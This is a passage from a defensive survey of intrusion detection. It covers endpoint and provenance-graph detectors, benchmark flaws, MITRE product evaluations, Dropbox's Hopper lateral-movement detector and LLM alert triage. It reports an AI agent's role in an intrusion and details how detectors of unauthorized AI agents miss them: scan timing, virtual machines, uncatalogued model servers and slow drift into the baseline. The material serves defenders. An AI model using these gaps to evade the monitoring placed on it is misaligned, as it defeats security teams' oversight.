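The effect is smaller but still large if *q* varies smoothly between intrusions. Javed and Paxson used a beta distribution to describe how the chance of a failed login varied. If *q* follows a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 9, its mean is 0.1, and the chance of *k* unnoticed steps is 9/(9 + *k*). That chance is 31 percent for 20 steps and 8 percent for 100 steps. The formula for independent steps gives only 0.003 percent for 100 steps. Any variation in *q* raises the chance of a long run of misses, because the intrusions that last longest are mostly those the detector is least likely to catch.

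An endpoint sensor's *q* is zero on some of the machines in Mandiant's cases. Many routers, VPN gateways and hypervisors (programs that run several virtual machines on one computer) can't run endpoint sensors, and the intruders who used BRICKSTORM chose such equipment. Mandiant recommends monitoring these devices' network traffic instead. Even a weak second sensor helps if it doesn't share the first one's blind spots. In the example where half of all intrusions are invisible to the first sensor, adding an independent sensor that detects 5 percent of steps everywhere reduces the chance of 20 undetected steps from 51 percent to 18 percent.

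## Endpoint detection: judging what a program does on the machine

Network traffic shows that one machine contacted another, but rarely which program did it or what that program did next. An endpoint sensor is software on the computer itself that records this activity. When a process (a running program) starts, the sensor records its command line, its user account and the parent process that started it. It also records logins, network connections and access to sensitive files, such as those that hold passwords or keys.

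Endpoint detection uses these records to recognize an intrusion by what programs do rather than by their code. One action often leaves several records. For a program that runs on a schedule, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense lists the Windows task log, the process record from Microsoft's Sysmon tool and, on Linux, changes to the files that hold the schedule.

### From single events to an alert

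Suppose a company processes datasets with worker programs on a cluster, a group of machines that share the work. A service called the controller decides which programs run on which machine. One morning, an engineer troubleshoots a worker, and the sensor records three events:

| Time | Event | What the sensor records |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | The worker starts a shell, a program that runs typed commands | Parent process, new process, command line, account |
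| 10:02:40 | The shell reads a file that holds the worker's credentials | Process, file, account |
| 10:03:05 | A program started from the shell contacts the controller | Process, parent process, address, port |

A behavior rule can link these events. It might raise an alert if a worker starts a shell and, within ten minutes, that shell or one of its descendants reads a credential file and contacts the controller. The parent-child records let the rule exclude an unrelated program that reads the same file.

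Alerting only when several events occur together reduces false alarms. If 5 percent of 1,000 workers start a shell on a given day, 20 percent read a credential file and 30 percent contact the controller, a rule that alerts on just one of these events produces between 50 and 300 alerts. If the events were independent, all three would coincide on 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 3 workers. In practice they are not independent, because a startup script may do all three, and it would then trigger the rule every time it ran. Administrators can exempt the script, but then an intruder who takes it over won't trigger the rule either.

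Many published rules have this form. One in ATT&CK, a catalog of intruder techniques kept by the American nonprofit MITRE, detects a change to the settings Windows uses to find programs, followed by the launch of a program that has the name of a system tool but runs from a folder ordinary users can write to. After an AI agent followed a path much like the one above in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, the security company Elastic recommended several rules for workers. It advises customers to keep the most important ones on even when the parent process is an approved program.

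An analyst who receives the alert can check the process tree and ask the engineer about it. If nobody can explain the activity, the analyst can isolate the machine. The sensor then blocks all of the machine's network connections except the one to the security team's server, so the team can still examine it. Some products isolate machines automatically, which is faster but stops the worker's jobs if the alert is false. Isolation doesn't cancel a credential that the intruder has already copied, so an administrator has to replace that credential.

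### Linking events by cause

A rule that only matches events within ten minutes of each other misses the same three events if they occur over three weeks. Provenance graphs avoid this problem because they link events by cause. Each process, file and network connection is a node, and each event, such as a process reading a file, is an edge that points in the direction the data or control flowed.

In the example, an analyst could start at the connection to the controller and trace backward to the shell, the worker and the dataset that the worker had just read. If that dataset had carried an attack, tracing forward from it would show what else it affected. The time between events makes no difference. If one process writes a program to disk in March and another runs it in June, both processes have an edge to the same file.

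Long-running processes make provenance graphs hard to use. If a worker process has read 10,000 datasets, each one has a possible causal link to everything the process did after reading it. Researchers call this dependence explosion, and much of the research on provenance graphs is about how to decide which links matter.

Several recent detectors learn what a normal graph looks like. Velox and Orthrus, for example, learn to predict the type of each event from the nodes it connects. A node's score is the largest prediction error among its events, and the detector raises an alarm if that score exceeds the highest score seen during a calibration period of normal activity.

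Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, showed that this threshold fixes the false alarm rate without anyone choosing it. Suppose the calibration period contains *N* harmless scores, and a new harmless node's score comes from the same distribution. Each of the *N* + 1 scores is equally likely to be the highest, so the new one sets off an alarm with probability

1 / (*N* + 1)

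A machine calibrated on 30 days of activity will therefore raise about one false alarm every 30 days, if its behavior stays the same. Ten thousand such machines would raise about 330 a day. Using one threshold for every machine would reduce this to one false alarm a month across the company, but that threshold would be as high as the score of the strangest harmless event on any machine, so it would miss more intrusions. When Moon and colleagues calibrated a detector on only part of a day's scores, the median number of false alarms rose from 2 to 464.

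### Testing provenance detectors

Most published results come from datasets that DARPA, the US military's research agency, produced by having a team attack computers that recorded their own activity. *Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026) presents a detector called ProvFusion and tests it on six of these datasets. On average, ProvFusion flagged 24.8 malicious nodes and 6.2 harmless ones, so 80 percent of its alarms were correct. Velox, the next best, flagged 7.2 malicious nodes and 136.5 harmless ones, so only 5 percent of its alarms were correct. ProvFusion's developers reported these figures themselves, after labeling 21 additional nodes as malicious.

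Independent tests of other detectors give reason for caution. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues, 2026) compared Velox, Orthrus and Magic with a simple allowlist that flags any process whose program name or path did not occur in the training data. The study used four DARPA datasets and chose every threshold without looking at the test period.

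The table compares the allowlist with Velox. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. F1 combines precision with the share of malicious processes found, and is low if either is low.

| Dataset | Allowlist: precision | F1 | False alarm rate | Velox: precision | F1 | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadets | 43% | 0.021 | 0.12% | 88% | 0.007 | 0.01% |
| FiveDirections | 0.3% | 0.006 | 0.14% | 0% | 0 | 0.00% |
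| Trace | 6% | 0.107 | 0.03% | 0% | 0 | 0.08% |
| Theia | 18% | 0.273 | 0.24% | 14% | 0.097 | 0.04% |

The allowlist had the best F1 on all four datasets, even against Theseus, a more elaborate model that Guerra and colleagues built. Theseus did better on Theia when they lowered its threshold by 40 percent, reaching an F1 of 0.623 with a false alarm rate of 0.03 percent. But they found this setting by trying thresholds on the test data, which a defender can't do in advance.

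A detector can be useful despite a very low F1. On Cadets, Velox found fewer than 1 percent of the malicious processes, but nearly nine in ten of its alarms were correct. One correct alarm may be enough to start an investigation, though the analyst must then find the rest of the intrusion with little help from the detector.

The allowlist's success suggests that high scores on these datasets depend mostly on noticing unfamiliar programs. Guerra and colleagues did not propose the allowlist as a defense, because it misses any attack that uses only programs already on the machine. A well-informed intruder may need no others, and the datasets provide little evidence of how well the learned detectors would catch such an attack.

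Moon and colleagues found a different problem when they audited the code of nine detectors. ThreaTrace reported a precision of 94 percent on Cadets, although only seven of its 994 alarms were on nodes that its own labels marked as malicious. Its scoring method counted malicious nodes within two steps of an alarm as detected and left out false alarms within two steps of a malicious node. Four of the nine programs also used the test labels to choose a model or threshold. When Moon and colleagues removed this advantage from four versions of the word2vec-based detectors, their scores fell by 0.16 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the detectors' ranking stayed the same.

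Results were worse on company data. In *How Far Should We Need to Go*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested five detectors on records that included two attacks on customers of two commercial security services. One attack installed cryptocurrency-mining software on more than 2,000 cloud machines. In the other, an intruder had been stealing information since before the sensor was installed, so the detectors' training data already contained malicious activity.

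Xiao and colleagues measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random malicious node scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 50 percent. The average AUC was 61 percent for the mining attack and 57 percent for the information theft. Nodlink did best, with more than 90 percent on both, but at its default threshold it raised 39,830 false alarms on one machine in the mining test. Orthrus raised nine false alarms but found only nine of about 31,700 malicious nodes.

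With no attack in progress, three of the five detectors flagged more than 23 percent of harmless nodes on a computer whose activity changed daily. About half of the false alarms from two of the detectors involved activities that appeared only rarely in the training data. Xiao and colleagues then grouped similar alarms from Nodlink so that an analyst could check one from each group, which reduced the analyst's work by two thirds.

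None of these tests shows how well the detectors link events across long gaps. For both real attacks, Xiao and colleagues trained on four days of records. Guerra and colleagues used only five days of the Trace dataset to limit computation, and Theseus examines the graph in 15-minute pieces. An analyst can still trace a cause back over months if the records exist, but these detectors may not raise the alarm that would prompt an analyst to look.

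### What MITRE's evaluations measure

MITRE also tests commercial products. Its staff imitate a known group of intruders step by step and record what each product reports. The latest published round, which MITRE (2025) released in December, had one scenario based on Scattered Spider, a criminal group that exploits identity systems and cloud services, and another based on Mustang Panda, a Chinese espionage group. It was the first round to include early reconnaissance and attacks on cloud infrastructure.

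The detection tests covered 16 steps divided into 90 smaller actions. For each action, MITRE records whether the product detected it and how much detail the product gave. According to Cynet's *1H 2026 Examination of Cyber Hostility and Operations*, a "technique" detection shows the analyst what the intruder did, why and how. A "tactic" detection leaves out the how, and a "general" detection gives even less detail.

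MITRE publishes these results without scores or rankings, so any percentage in an advertisement was calculated by someone else. According to *EDR und XDR*, an article in the German trade publication IT-Administrator, vendors know months ahead which group MITRE will imitate and can prepare their products for it. They can also change the configuration during the test, and MITRE marks any detection that appears only after such a change. In the 2021 round, one action could produce several detections, so a careless calculation could give a detection rate above 100 percent.

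Sophos reported 100 percent detection in the 2025 round, including technique-level detections for 86 of the 90 actions. According to a footnote, these results come from the run with configuration changes. They show that Sophos could set up its product to detect a known sequence of actions, but not how many actions by an unfamiliar intruder it would detect with a customer's settings.

The percentage also doesn't show how many alerts each product generated. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* found that Sophos and Trend Micro generated hundreds of alerts in the detection tests, while CrowdStrike, Cybereason and ESET generated a few per scenario. Products with few alerts had not necessarily missed more, because some combine related alerts into one case.

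MITRE tested for false alarms separately, using only harmless actions. Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos blocked at least one of them. This is useful evidence, but a short list of harmless actions can't establish the false alarm rate at a company where thousands of people use computers every day.

Only 11 vendors took part, down from 19 in 2024, and Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks were absent. Field Effect (2026) announced in May that it would join a 2026 round. In September, Poireault (2026) reported in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* that CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos had joined a program run by SE Labs as MITRE's evaluations faced changes.

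Another laboratory, AV-Comparatives, has begun to use AI in its tests. *Toughest Test Yet* (2026) reports that 11 of 14 products reached the 92 percent needed for certification against 50 attack scenarios, several of which the testers had built with AI assistance. The results show how products handle tools that AI helped to write, but not how they handle an AI agent that chooses its own next step.

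### Less dependence on speed

A rule that responds to a single action, such as a worker reading a credential file it never needs, doesn't depend on the intruder moving fast or making failed connections. An intruder who already knows which machine to attack next may still have to run a program or read a credential there, and the sensor can record either action.

A rule that requires several events within a time limit can miss an attacker who acts slowly. Elastic notes that sequences of events are also easier to evade than a single lasting sign of an intrusion. But a single event usually has more harmless explanations, so defenders must accept more false alarms or choose events that are rare in normal use.

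The chance of detecting each step seems to be much lower in practice than in MITRE's tests. Picus Security's *Picus Research Finds Defenses Block Only 37% of Post-Compromise Attacker Actions* (2026) describes 338 million simulated attacks in customers' working environments. Their systems logged 58 percent of the attacks but raised alerts for only 14 percent. Defenses blocked quiet actions, such as finding shared files and collecting credentials, about one time in ten. Picus sells this kind of testing, so it benefits from showing gaps, but the difference between logging and alerting is large enough to matter despite that bias.

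### Where endpoint sensors fail

Some machines have no sensor, including the network equipment that BRICKSTORM's operators chose, many cameras, printers and other connected devices, and contractors' laptops. MITRE's 2025 round included such unmanaged devices, and Forrester calls them a blind spot for many of the products. When an intruder moves from one of these devices to a machine that has a sensor, the sensor can still record the incoming login and whatever the intruder runs there.

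Many cloud programs run in containers, which are isolated environments that may exist for only a few minutes. A container can have a sensor, but the sensor's records disappear with the container unless the sensor sends them elsewhere. Elastic recommends combining these records with the cluster controller's log, which shows who requested credentials or created new containers even after the original container is gone.

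Legitimate administration tools cause a different problem, since the sensor records the action but can't determine who intended it. Forrester's *Don't Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* notes that one technique MITRE tests is starting a Unix shell, which administrators do all the time. In the 2025 round, MITRE dropped a test in which an intruder changed a login system's trust settings, because this was too hard to distinguish from ordinary administration. The distinction is even harder to make when an intruder uses valid stolen credentials.

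Provenance graphs also reach back only as far as the stored event history. If a company no longer has its records from March, it may trace a program run in June to a file that arrived in March, but it can't tell where that file came from. In Xiao and colleagues' second case, the intruder got in before the sensor was installed, so keeping records longer would not have shown how the intrusion began.

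Somebody must also act on the alerts. In the mining test, Nodlink correctly flagged about 27,300 nodes that belonged to only 112 distinct programs, files or connections, because each run of the same program became a new node. An analyst could spend days finding the same attack repeatedly. Grouping alerts helps, but a company may still not notice an intrusion. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency gained control of the central account system at two organizations in test intrusions, and that only one security team detected and contained the initial intrusion.

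### Recognizing an AI agent

If a sensor could tell that a program was an AI agent, defenders could check whether anyone had approved it. Responders to the Hugging Face intrusion noticed that the agent repeated commands that had already succeeded and followed skillful steps with malformed ones. Elastic suggests using such signs as context for other alerts, not as grounds for blocking a program. These signs may also become less common as agents improve.

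In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) studied agents that employees run on company computers without permission. They argue that the pattern of processes and connections cannot identify an agent, because an ordinary program can have the same pattern. Suppose a script repeatedly contacts a language model over the Internet and runs commands in a shell. If it contacts a software library instead, it becomes an ordinary automation script, but its processes and the timing of its connections stay the same. A detector that uses only these features must flag both scripts or neither.

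Their program, Agent Detector, therefore also checks which service a process contacts. Once an hour, it compares the computer's connections with a catalog of 184 entries for language model services. If a process is connected to one of these services and has started a shell, the program reports a probable agent. It also looks for installed AI tools, their configuration files and models that run on the computer. It shows the user a notice but doesn't block anything.

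Canale and Soulis tested it on one Windows laptop with 12 artificial agents and nine harmless workloads. Three of the harmless workloads were copies of agents that contacted ordinary services. They ran each case five times and used the majority result. They compared it with a list of known program names and two rules based only on behavior.

| Detector | Agents found (of 12) | Harmless workloads flagged (of 9) |
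|---|---|---|
| Names of known AI programs | 0 | 0 |
| Script interpreter with an encrypted connection and a shell | 9 | 4 |
| Any process with an encrypted connection and a shell | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

Both behavior rules flagged all three copies, but they also flagged a routine software installation. More detailed rules might do better, for example by measuring how a model's answer arrives piece by piece, but Canale and Soulis did not test any.

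Agent Detector's perfect result is less impressive than it looks. Canale and Soulis had corrected the program after earlier runs of the same test, and they scanned each agent within seconds of starting it. The test also included only nine harmless workloads. Even if these were a random sample, zero false alarms would be consistent with a false alarm rate as high as 28 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

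Many services share Internet addresses with unrelated websites, so Agent Detector identifies them from Windows' temporary record of recently used domain names. In further tests, those entries lasted five minutes at most. Agent Detector could not recognize an agent that kept a connection open for longer, so an hourly scan would usually miss it.

Another agent contacted its model only occasionally, at a service with its own addresses. Agent Detector found it in 15 of 40 scans run at random times. At that rate, an agent working for eight hours would escape all eight hourly scans about 2 percent of the time if the scans were independent, but they may not be. In the main test, the agent and the scanner both ran on regular schedules, and with administrator rights the scanner missed the agent in all five runs because its scans always came at the wrong moment.

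Agent Detector also missed an agent that ran for only five seconds, one inside a virtual machine, and one that reached its model through a server not in the catalog. If an agent ran on another computer and only sent commands to the compromised one, the compromised computer would not connect to a model.

Canale and Soulis designed their program for employees who don't try to hide what they are doing, and they don't claim it can find hostile agents. They say an endpoint detector can't win against a determined user with administrator rights. Against such a user, they recommend removing those rights, adding network controls, and raising an alert when a computer hasn't sent a scan report for more than a day.

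## Anomaly detection in logins and internal traffic

An intruder with a valid credential can reach another machine without a failed connection or unusual software. The intruder still has to log in, though, and most operating systems record logins by default. Each record gives the time, the account, and the source and destination machines. Each login in a targeted intrusion may look ordinary, but together they may form a route through the network that doesn't match anyone's work.

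Anomaly detection flags activity that departs from a model of what is normal. For logins, the simplest model counts how often each pair of machines has connected before, and the detector flags the rare pairs. According to *Designing a reliable lateral movement detector using a graph foundation model* (2025), the method's main shortcoming is its many false alarms. In *Hopper*, Ho, Dhiman and colleagues (2021) measured the problem at Dropbox, a file storage company. Even after they removed most routine logins, flagging every route with no recent history would have raised more than 24,000 alarms in 15 months. Employees took new routes when they were on call for their team, came back from a long vacation or needed a service that was unusual for their job.

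Ho and colleagues therefore based their detector, Hopper, on what an intruder has to do. The first compromised machine often has no access to the valuable data, in which case the intruder must obtain someone else's credentials and use them to reach a machine that the first victim could not access.

### From single logins to paths

Hopper builds a graph in which each machine is a node and each login is an arrow from one machine to another, marked with the time and the account. Suppose an intruder who controls Alice's laptop logs in to server Y with her account, finds the credentials of an administrator named Bob there, and uses them to log in to server Z. The records contain two unremarkable events, a login to Y under Alice's account and a login from Y to Z under Bob's.

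To find out who caused the second login, Hopper traces backward to every login that reached Y in the previous 24 hours, the longest a remote session could last at Dropbox. It repeats this step until it reaches the start of each possible path. If a path starts at a laptop, Hopper attributes the whole path to the laptop's owner. If it starts at a server, Hopper attributes it to the account that made the first login. There are three possible results:

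- If every login on the path used the credentials of the person who started it, the path is benign.
- If Alice logged in to Y during those 24 hours and Bob did not, someone who started at Alice's laptop must have switched to Bob's credentials. The switch is clear.
- If both of them logged in to Y, either could have caused the login to Z. The path is unclear.

Hopper looks for login paths in which a person switches to credentials other than their own and reaches a machine that their own credentials could not access. Login records don't list permissions, so Hopper assumes a person lacks access to any machine they have not accessed in the past 30 days. If the switch is clear and the path then reaches such a machine, Hopper raises an alert without using any statistics.

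An unclear path also has to reach a machine that is new to the person who may have started it. Hopper then calculates how rare the path is from three counts over the past 30 days:

1. the number of days on which someone used the rarest login before the switch
2. the number of days on which someone used the rarest login from the switch onward
3. the number of days on which any path connected the first machine to the last

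For each of the three counts, Hopper finds the share of past paths with a higher value, then multiplies the shares. If a path is rarer than 98, 95 and 99 percent of past paths on the three counts, its score is 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.99 ≈ 0.92. A past login with four possible paths would otherwise count four times, so Hopper gives each of those paths a weight of one quarter.

The security team sets a daily budget for alerts on unclear paths. With a budget of five, Hopper compares a new path with the 150 highest-scoring paths of the past 30 days and raises an alert if the new path scores at least as high as the lowest of them.

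### Fifteen months at Dropbox

The records covered 784 million successful logins by 634 accounts on 2,327 machines, from January 2019 to April 2020. Most were routine events that Windows also records as logins, such as a computer sending a print job or requesting an access ticket. After Ho and colleagues removed these and the most regular automated logins, 3.5 million were left, with a median of about 4,100 a day. They used the first two months to build a history and the other 13 to test Hopper.

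Dropbox knew of no lateral movement in the data except one exercise by its red team, employees who imitate intruders. Ho and colleagues added 326 simulated attacks that started from the machines of 50 randomly chosen employees. Some spread to as many machines as possible, some stopped at the first machine the victim could not access, and some headed for a high-value server. The attacks also differed in how carefully they imitated normal use.

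| Attacks | Detected / total | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| No attempt at stealth | 113 / 122 | 93% |
| Only routes that real users had taken | 37 / 41 | 90% |
| Only credentials whose owner had recently logged in to the same machine | 121 / 123 | 98% |
| Both restrictions | 38 / 41 | 93% |
| All | 309 / 327 | 94.5% |

Hopper raised 3,560 false alarms in 396 days, or about nine a day. Ho and colleagues compared it with SAL, their name for a detector by Siadati and Memon that looks for unusual single logins. SAL raised 27,927 false alarms to detect as many attacks as Hopper. When limited to about the same number of false alarms as Hopper, it detected 156 attacks.

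Hopper missed 18 attacks. Nine involved incorrect data about who owned a machine or whether it was a laptop or a server. In the other nine, the attacker used only login routes that the real user had used on at least three earlier days. With a budget of 11 alerts a day, Hopper would have caught all nine of these, but it would also have raised more false alarms.

The simulated attacks are weaker evidence than the detection rate suggests, because the same team designed the detector and the attacks. The red team's exercise is a more independent test, because Ho and colleagues did not look at it until they had finalized Hopper's design. Hopper ranked the red team's path as the most suspicious of the day, but one exercise can't establish a detection rate.

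Hopper's rules don't depend on how many machines an intruder reaches in a day, but its 24-hour limit can cause it to miss slow movement. Hopper can't connect a login to an arrival three days earlier, so it may attribute the intruder's login to Bob. Doubling the limit lowered the detection rate to 89.9 percent and left false alarms at nine a day.

For 37 of the 50 employees, an attacker who started at their machine either had no route to a high-value server or had to make at least one rare login to reach one.

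Ho and colleagues designed Hopper to detect intruders who log in by hand, not malware that spreads by itself. An AI agent that uses stolen credentials would leave the same kind of login record as a person. If the agent instead entered a machine through a software flaw, Hopper might have no login to analyze.

### Ten malicious logins among a million

Nine false alarms a day is a manageable number, but Hopper's false alarm rate of 0.12 percent would be far too high for all of Dropbox's logins. Suppose a company has 1,000,000 logins a day, of which 10 are malicious. A detector flags 99 percent of the malicious logins and 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. It raises 9.9 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. If *p* is the share of logins that are malicious, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is correct is

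*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*) = 9.9 / (9.9 + 1,000) ≈ 1 percent

A perfect detection rate would add only one correct alarm every ten days. To make half of the alarms correct, the company would need to cut its false alarm rate a hundredfold, to about one in 100,000.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) calculated what share of alarms would be correct at a small computer installation. He assumed a million records a day, including ten from each of two intrusions. If the detector falsely flagged one in 100,000 harmless records, 66 percent of alarms would be correct if it caught every intrusion record, and 58 percent if it caught 70 percent of them. Axelsson doubted that detectors could achieve such a low false alarm rate. He expected a security officer who saw mostly false alarms to start ignoring all alarms, even if there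 were few enough to investigate.

Hopper's false alarm rate of 0.12 percent is slightly worse than the 0.1 percent in the example. It produced so few false alarms because Ho and colleagues first filtered out most of the logins, reducing them from about 1.8 million a day to 7,400. Without filtering, the same rate would have produced more than 2,000 false alarms a day. Even so, there were 3,560 false alarms alongside the only intrusion known to have actually taken place, the red team's exercise.

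### Sommer and Paxson's objections

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Sommer and Paxson asked why organizations rarely used machine learning to find intrusions when it worked so well for other tasks. They argued that mistakes are unusually harmful in this field. A shop loses little by recommending the wrong book, but a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can leave an intruder in the network.

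They also argued that machine learning is better at recognizing things that resemble its examples than at finding something new. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and legitimate mail, while an anomaly detector usually has examples only of normal activity, which varies enormously on a network. Researchers also had few realistic public datasets for testing their detectors.

Another objection was what they called the semantic gap. A detector can flag a login as unusual, but an analyst needs to know whether it is an attack or someone starting a new project.

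Sommer and Paxson advised machine-learning researchers to ask narrower questions, and Hopper, which Paxson helped develop, follows this advice. It searches for a particular kind of credential switch, and scores rarity only when it can't tell whether a switch took place. Its rule for clear switches alone caught 138 of the 309 detected attacks. Each alert names the laptop, the borrowed account and the new machine, so an analyst can check them.

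Defenders can also combine weak signals, as endpoint rules do when they require several events together. Suppose a second detector, such as one that watches for access to credential files, flags half of the malicious logins and 1 percent of the harmless ones. If the two detectors are independent and the company investigates only when both flag a login, the 1,000 false alarms fall to 10 and the 9.9 correct ones to about 5. A third of the remaining alarms are then correct. However, the company misses half of the malicious logins that the first detector caught, and false alarms fall by less if the same harmless work sets off both detectors.

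### Learning which connections to expect

Many recent detectors learn from the whole graph instead of following rules like Hopper's. They estimate how likely one machine is to connect to another and flag unlikely connections, a method called link prediction. *CyberGFM* (King, Trindade and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone in the personnel department logging in with administrator rights to the server that controls all accounts.

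CyberGFM adapts a method from language models. It follows random routes through the graph of harmless connections and treats each route as a sentence, with machines as the words. King and colleagues trained a small model to fill in hidden machines, then trained it further to judge the last connection in a route. When two machines connect for the first time, the model can still use information about which machines usually connect to one another.

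King and colleagues tested CyberGFM on records from Los Alamos National Laboratory (LANL) that include a red team exercise. They measured average precision, which is the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over all possible detection rates. CyberGFM scored 0.76 out of 1, compared with 0.23 for Argus, the best earlier detector.

The test was much easier than real use. King and colleagues included only logins from the first 14 of 58 days that used NTLM, a Windows protocol. They tested on all 439 malicious connections but only a tenth of the harmless ones, about 300,000, so roughly one connection in 700 was malicious. They also split the harmless connections into training and test data without regard to time, so the training data could include events from after the attack. They did this because many machines first appear in the records during or after the attack, and CyberGFM can't represent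 a machine absent from its training data, which is a serious limitation in a network that keeps adding machines.

*On Fair and Realistic Performance Evaluations for Graph-Based Lateral Movement Detectors* (Larroche, 2026) examines how such choices affect the results. Larroche, of the French national cybersecurity agency, retested three earlier detectors, though not CyberGFM. All the malicious logins in the LANL data use NTLM, so leaving out other protocols removes only harmless logins. Larroche kept all 370 million remote logins after the first 41 hours, of which 702 were malicious.

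He also used OpTC, a dataset from a simulated company network that DARPA published. Earlier studies had labeled all traffic from a compromised machine as malicious, which gave about 25,000 malicious connections. Larroche checked the records against the red team's report and found 1,359 malicious connections, of which 249 were lateral movement. The table gives average precision as a percentage.

| Detector | LANL: reported | LANL: retested | OpTC: reported | OpTC: all malicious traffic | OpTC: lateral movement only |
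|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pikachu | not given | 0.00 | not given | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| Euler | 5.23 | 0.02 | 8.8 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| Argus | 32.27 | 0.09 | 80.74 | 3.36 | 0.01 |

Argus had an AUC of 98 percent on the LANL data, but the data included 370 million harmless logins, and on average about 5.8 million of them were ranked as more suspicious than a malicious login.

The OpTC results are directly relevant to slow spread. The three detectors had AUCs between 80 and 86 percent for all malicious traffic, but between 43 and 53 percent for lateral movement alone, about the same as guessing. Larroche attributes the difference to other malicious traffic, such as scanning, being noisier and easier to detect.

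The retest may be somewhat too harsh. Larroche kept the settings that had worked best in the original studies instead of adjusting them to the new data. The publishers of the LANL data warn that their labels cover only part of the red team's activity, so some apparent false alarms may have been correct. Nearly all of the labeled logins also came from one machine in one exercise, and an analyst would not need an alarm for each one. These limitations are unlikely to explain a drop from 32 percent to 0.09, and Larroche concludes that detecting lateral movement remains an open problem.

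### When an intruder becomes part of the baseline

Networks change, so most anomaly detectors keep updating their model of normal activity. Suppose a detector counts how many machines an account logs in to each day and compares the count with a running average that moves one thirtieth of the way toward each new count. If the count rises steadily by *g* a day, the average stays about 30*g* behind. A detector that raises an alarm when the count is six above the average can therefore detect steady growth only above 0.2 a day. If the count grew by 0.1 a day, then after a year the account would be logging in to 36 more machines each day than at the start, but the count would never be more than three above the average.

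Such a detector measures how fast behavior changes, not whether the behavior is legitimate, so the longer it observes an intruder, the more normal the intruder looks. A long-window count has a different weakness, because it needs time to separate a small excess from noise.

Hopper also keeps a rolling 30-day history of logins. If an intruder's login goes unnoticed, it enters that history and makes the same route look less rare the next time, so the best chance to catch the intruder is the first time a route is used. If the intruder was there before the records began, as in the information theft that Xiao and colleagues studied, even the first recorded use may look familiar.

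A fixed reference, such as an asset inventory that lists who owns each laptop, doesn't change when an intruder repeats an action. If Bob's account logs in from Alice's laptop, Hopper counts this as a clear switch of credentials however often it has happened before. Its other condition, that the destination is new to Alice, still depends on the 30-day history. A list of the machines that Alice's role allows her to use would remove that dependence.

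Peer groups are harder to influence than the history of one account. SAL learns patterns such as engineers in New York logging in to machines in San Francisco, and it accepts a pattern only if enough users or machines have followed it. If the threshold were 20 percent of a team of 50, one compromised account could not make a pattern look normal. But SAL examines only rare routes. In one simulated attack, every login followed a route with some history, and SAL would have had to raise more than 14,000 alerts over the 13 months to detect it.

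Someone has to keep these references up to date. Incorrect inventory data caused half of Hopper's misses, and an employee who changes jobs will trigger false alarms until an administrator updates their role. Roles also help little if they permit almost everything. Ho and colleagues note that if many employees have broad access, an intruder may not need a second set of credentials, in which case Hopper's first property would never appear. They recommend that such organizations reduce people's permissions before investing in detection.

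### Service accounts and AI agents

Software generates much of the normal activity on a company network. Programs use service accounts, which aren't tied to any one person, to copy files between servers or start tests. At Dropbox, about 30 combinations of source, destination and account produced more than 16 million of the 19.5 million logins that remained after the first round of filtering. Ho and colleagues found these combinations by looking for accounts without an employee's name that logged in at least as often as an hourly program would, on at least half of all days. Hopper filtered out those logins after the security team reviewed the list.

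Less regular automation was harder to remove. Scripts that set up laptops for new owners caused 41.5 percent of the false alarms from Hopper's clear rule, and logins from laptops with a special service account caused about 10 percent more. Hopper flags an administrator's script because, like an intruder, it uses powerful credentials on a laptop that belongs to someone else.

AI agents are likely to add to this problem. An agent that chooses its own steps may take a different route for each task, so its logins would be too irregular to look like hourly automation. In Dropbox's data, which predates such agents, employees and programs produced about 53 login routes a day that had no recent history. If a company of that size ran 200 agents and each logged in to one new machine a day, the daily total would rise to about 250.

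If an agent logs in with its user's account, no one can tell from the records whether the agent, the user or an intruder was acting. Giving each agent a separate account would solve part of this problem. The company could then list the machines the agent's task requires and raise an alert at the first login to any other. Exempting agents from monitoring would help an intruder who took one over, as with any exempted script. Ho and colleagues point out that many of Dropbox's service accounts could send only a few kinds of commands to other machines and could not open a full session there, a safeguard that also suits agents.

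### Alert triage by language models

If detectors can't avoid false alarms, perhaps a language model can triage the alerts, deciding which ones deserve an investigation. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) lists Microsoft Security Copilot, Exabeam Copilot and Cymulate AI Copilot as systems that help with phishing triage, threat analysis and incident response. An agent can also gather more evidence before it decides, for example by retrieving logs or checking related users and machines.

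These descriptions cover what the products do but not how often they are right. AI-assisted triage flagged the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, but one success isn't enough to estimate an error rate.

A single accuracy figure would be misleading. In the example with 1,000 false alarms and 10 correct ones, a model that dismissed every alert would be right 99 percent of the time. A buyer needs to know both what share of real intrusions the model dismisses and what share of false alarms it lets through. If both error rates were 5 percent, analysts would receive about 50 false alarms and 9 or 10 correct ones. They would have far fewer alerts to review, although only about one in six would be real.

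The miss rate, the share of intrusions the model fails to escalate, is the more important error rate and also the harder one to measure, because real intrusions are rare. If a model escalates all ten intrusions in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. It would have to escalate 59 out of 59 to show that the rate is below 5 percent. The test should also include quiet intrusions, since a model may do well on noisy attacks and still dismiss a login that looks like routine maintenance.

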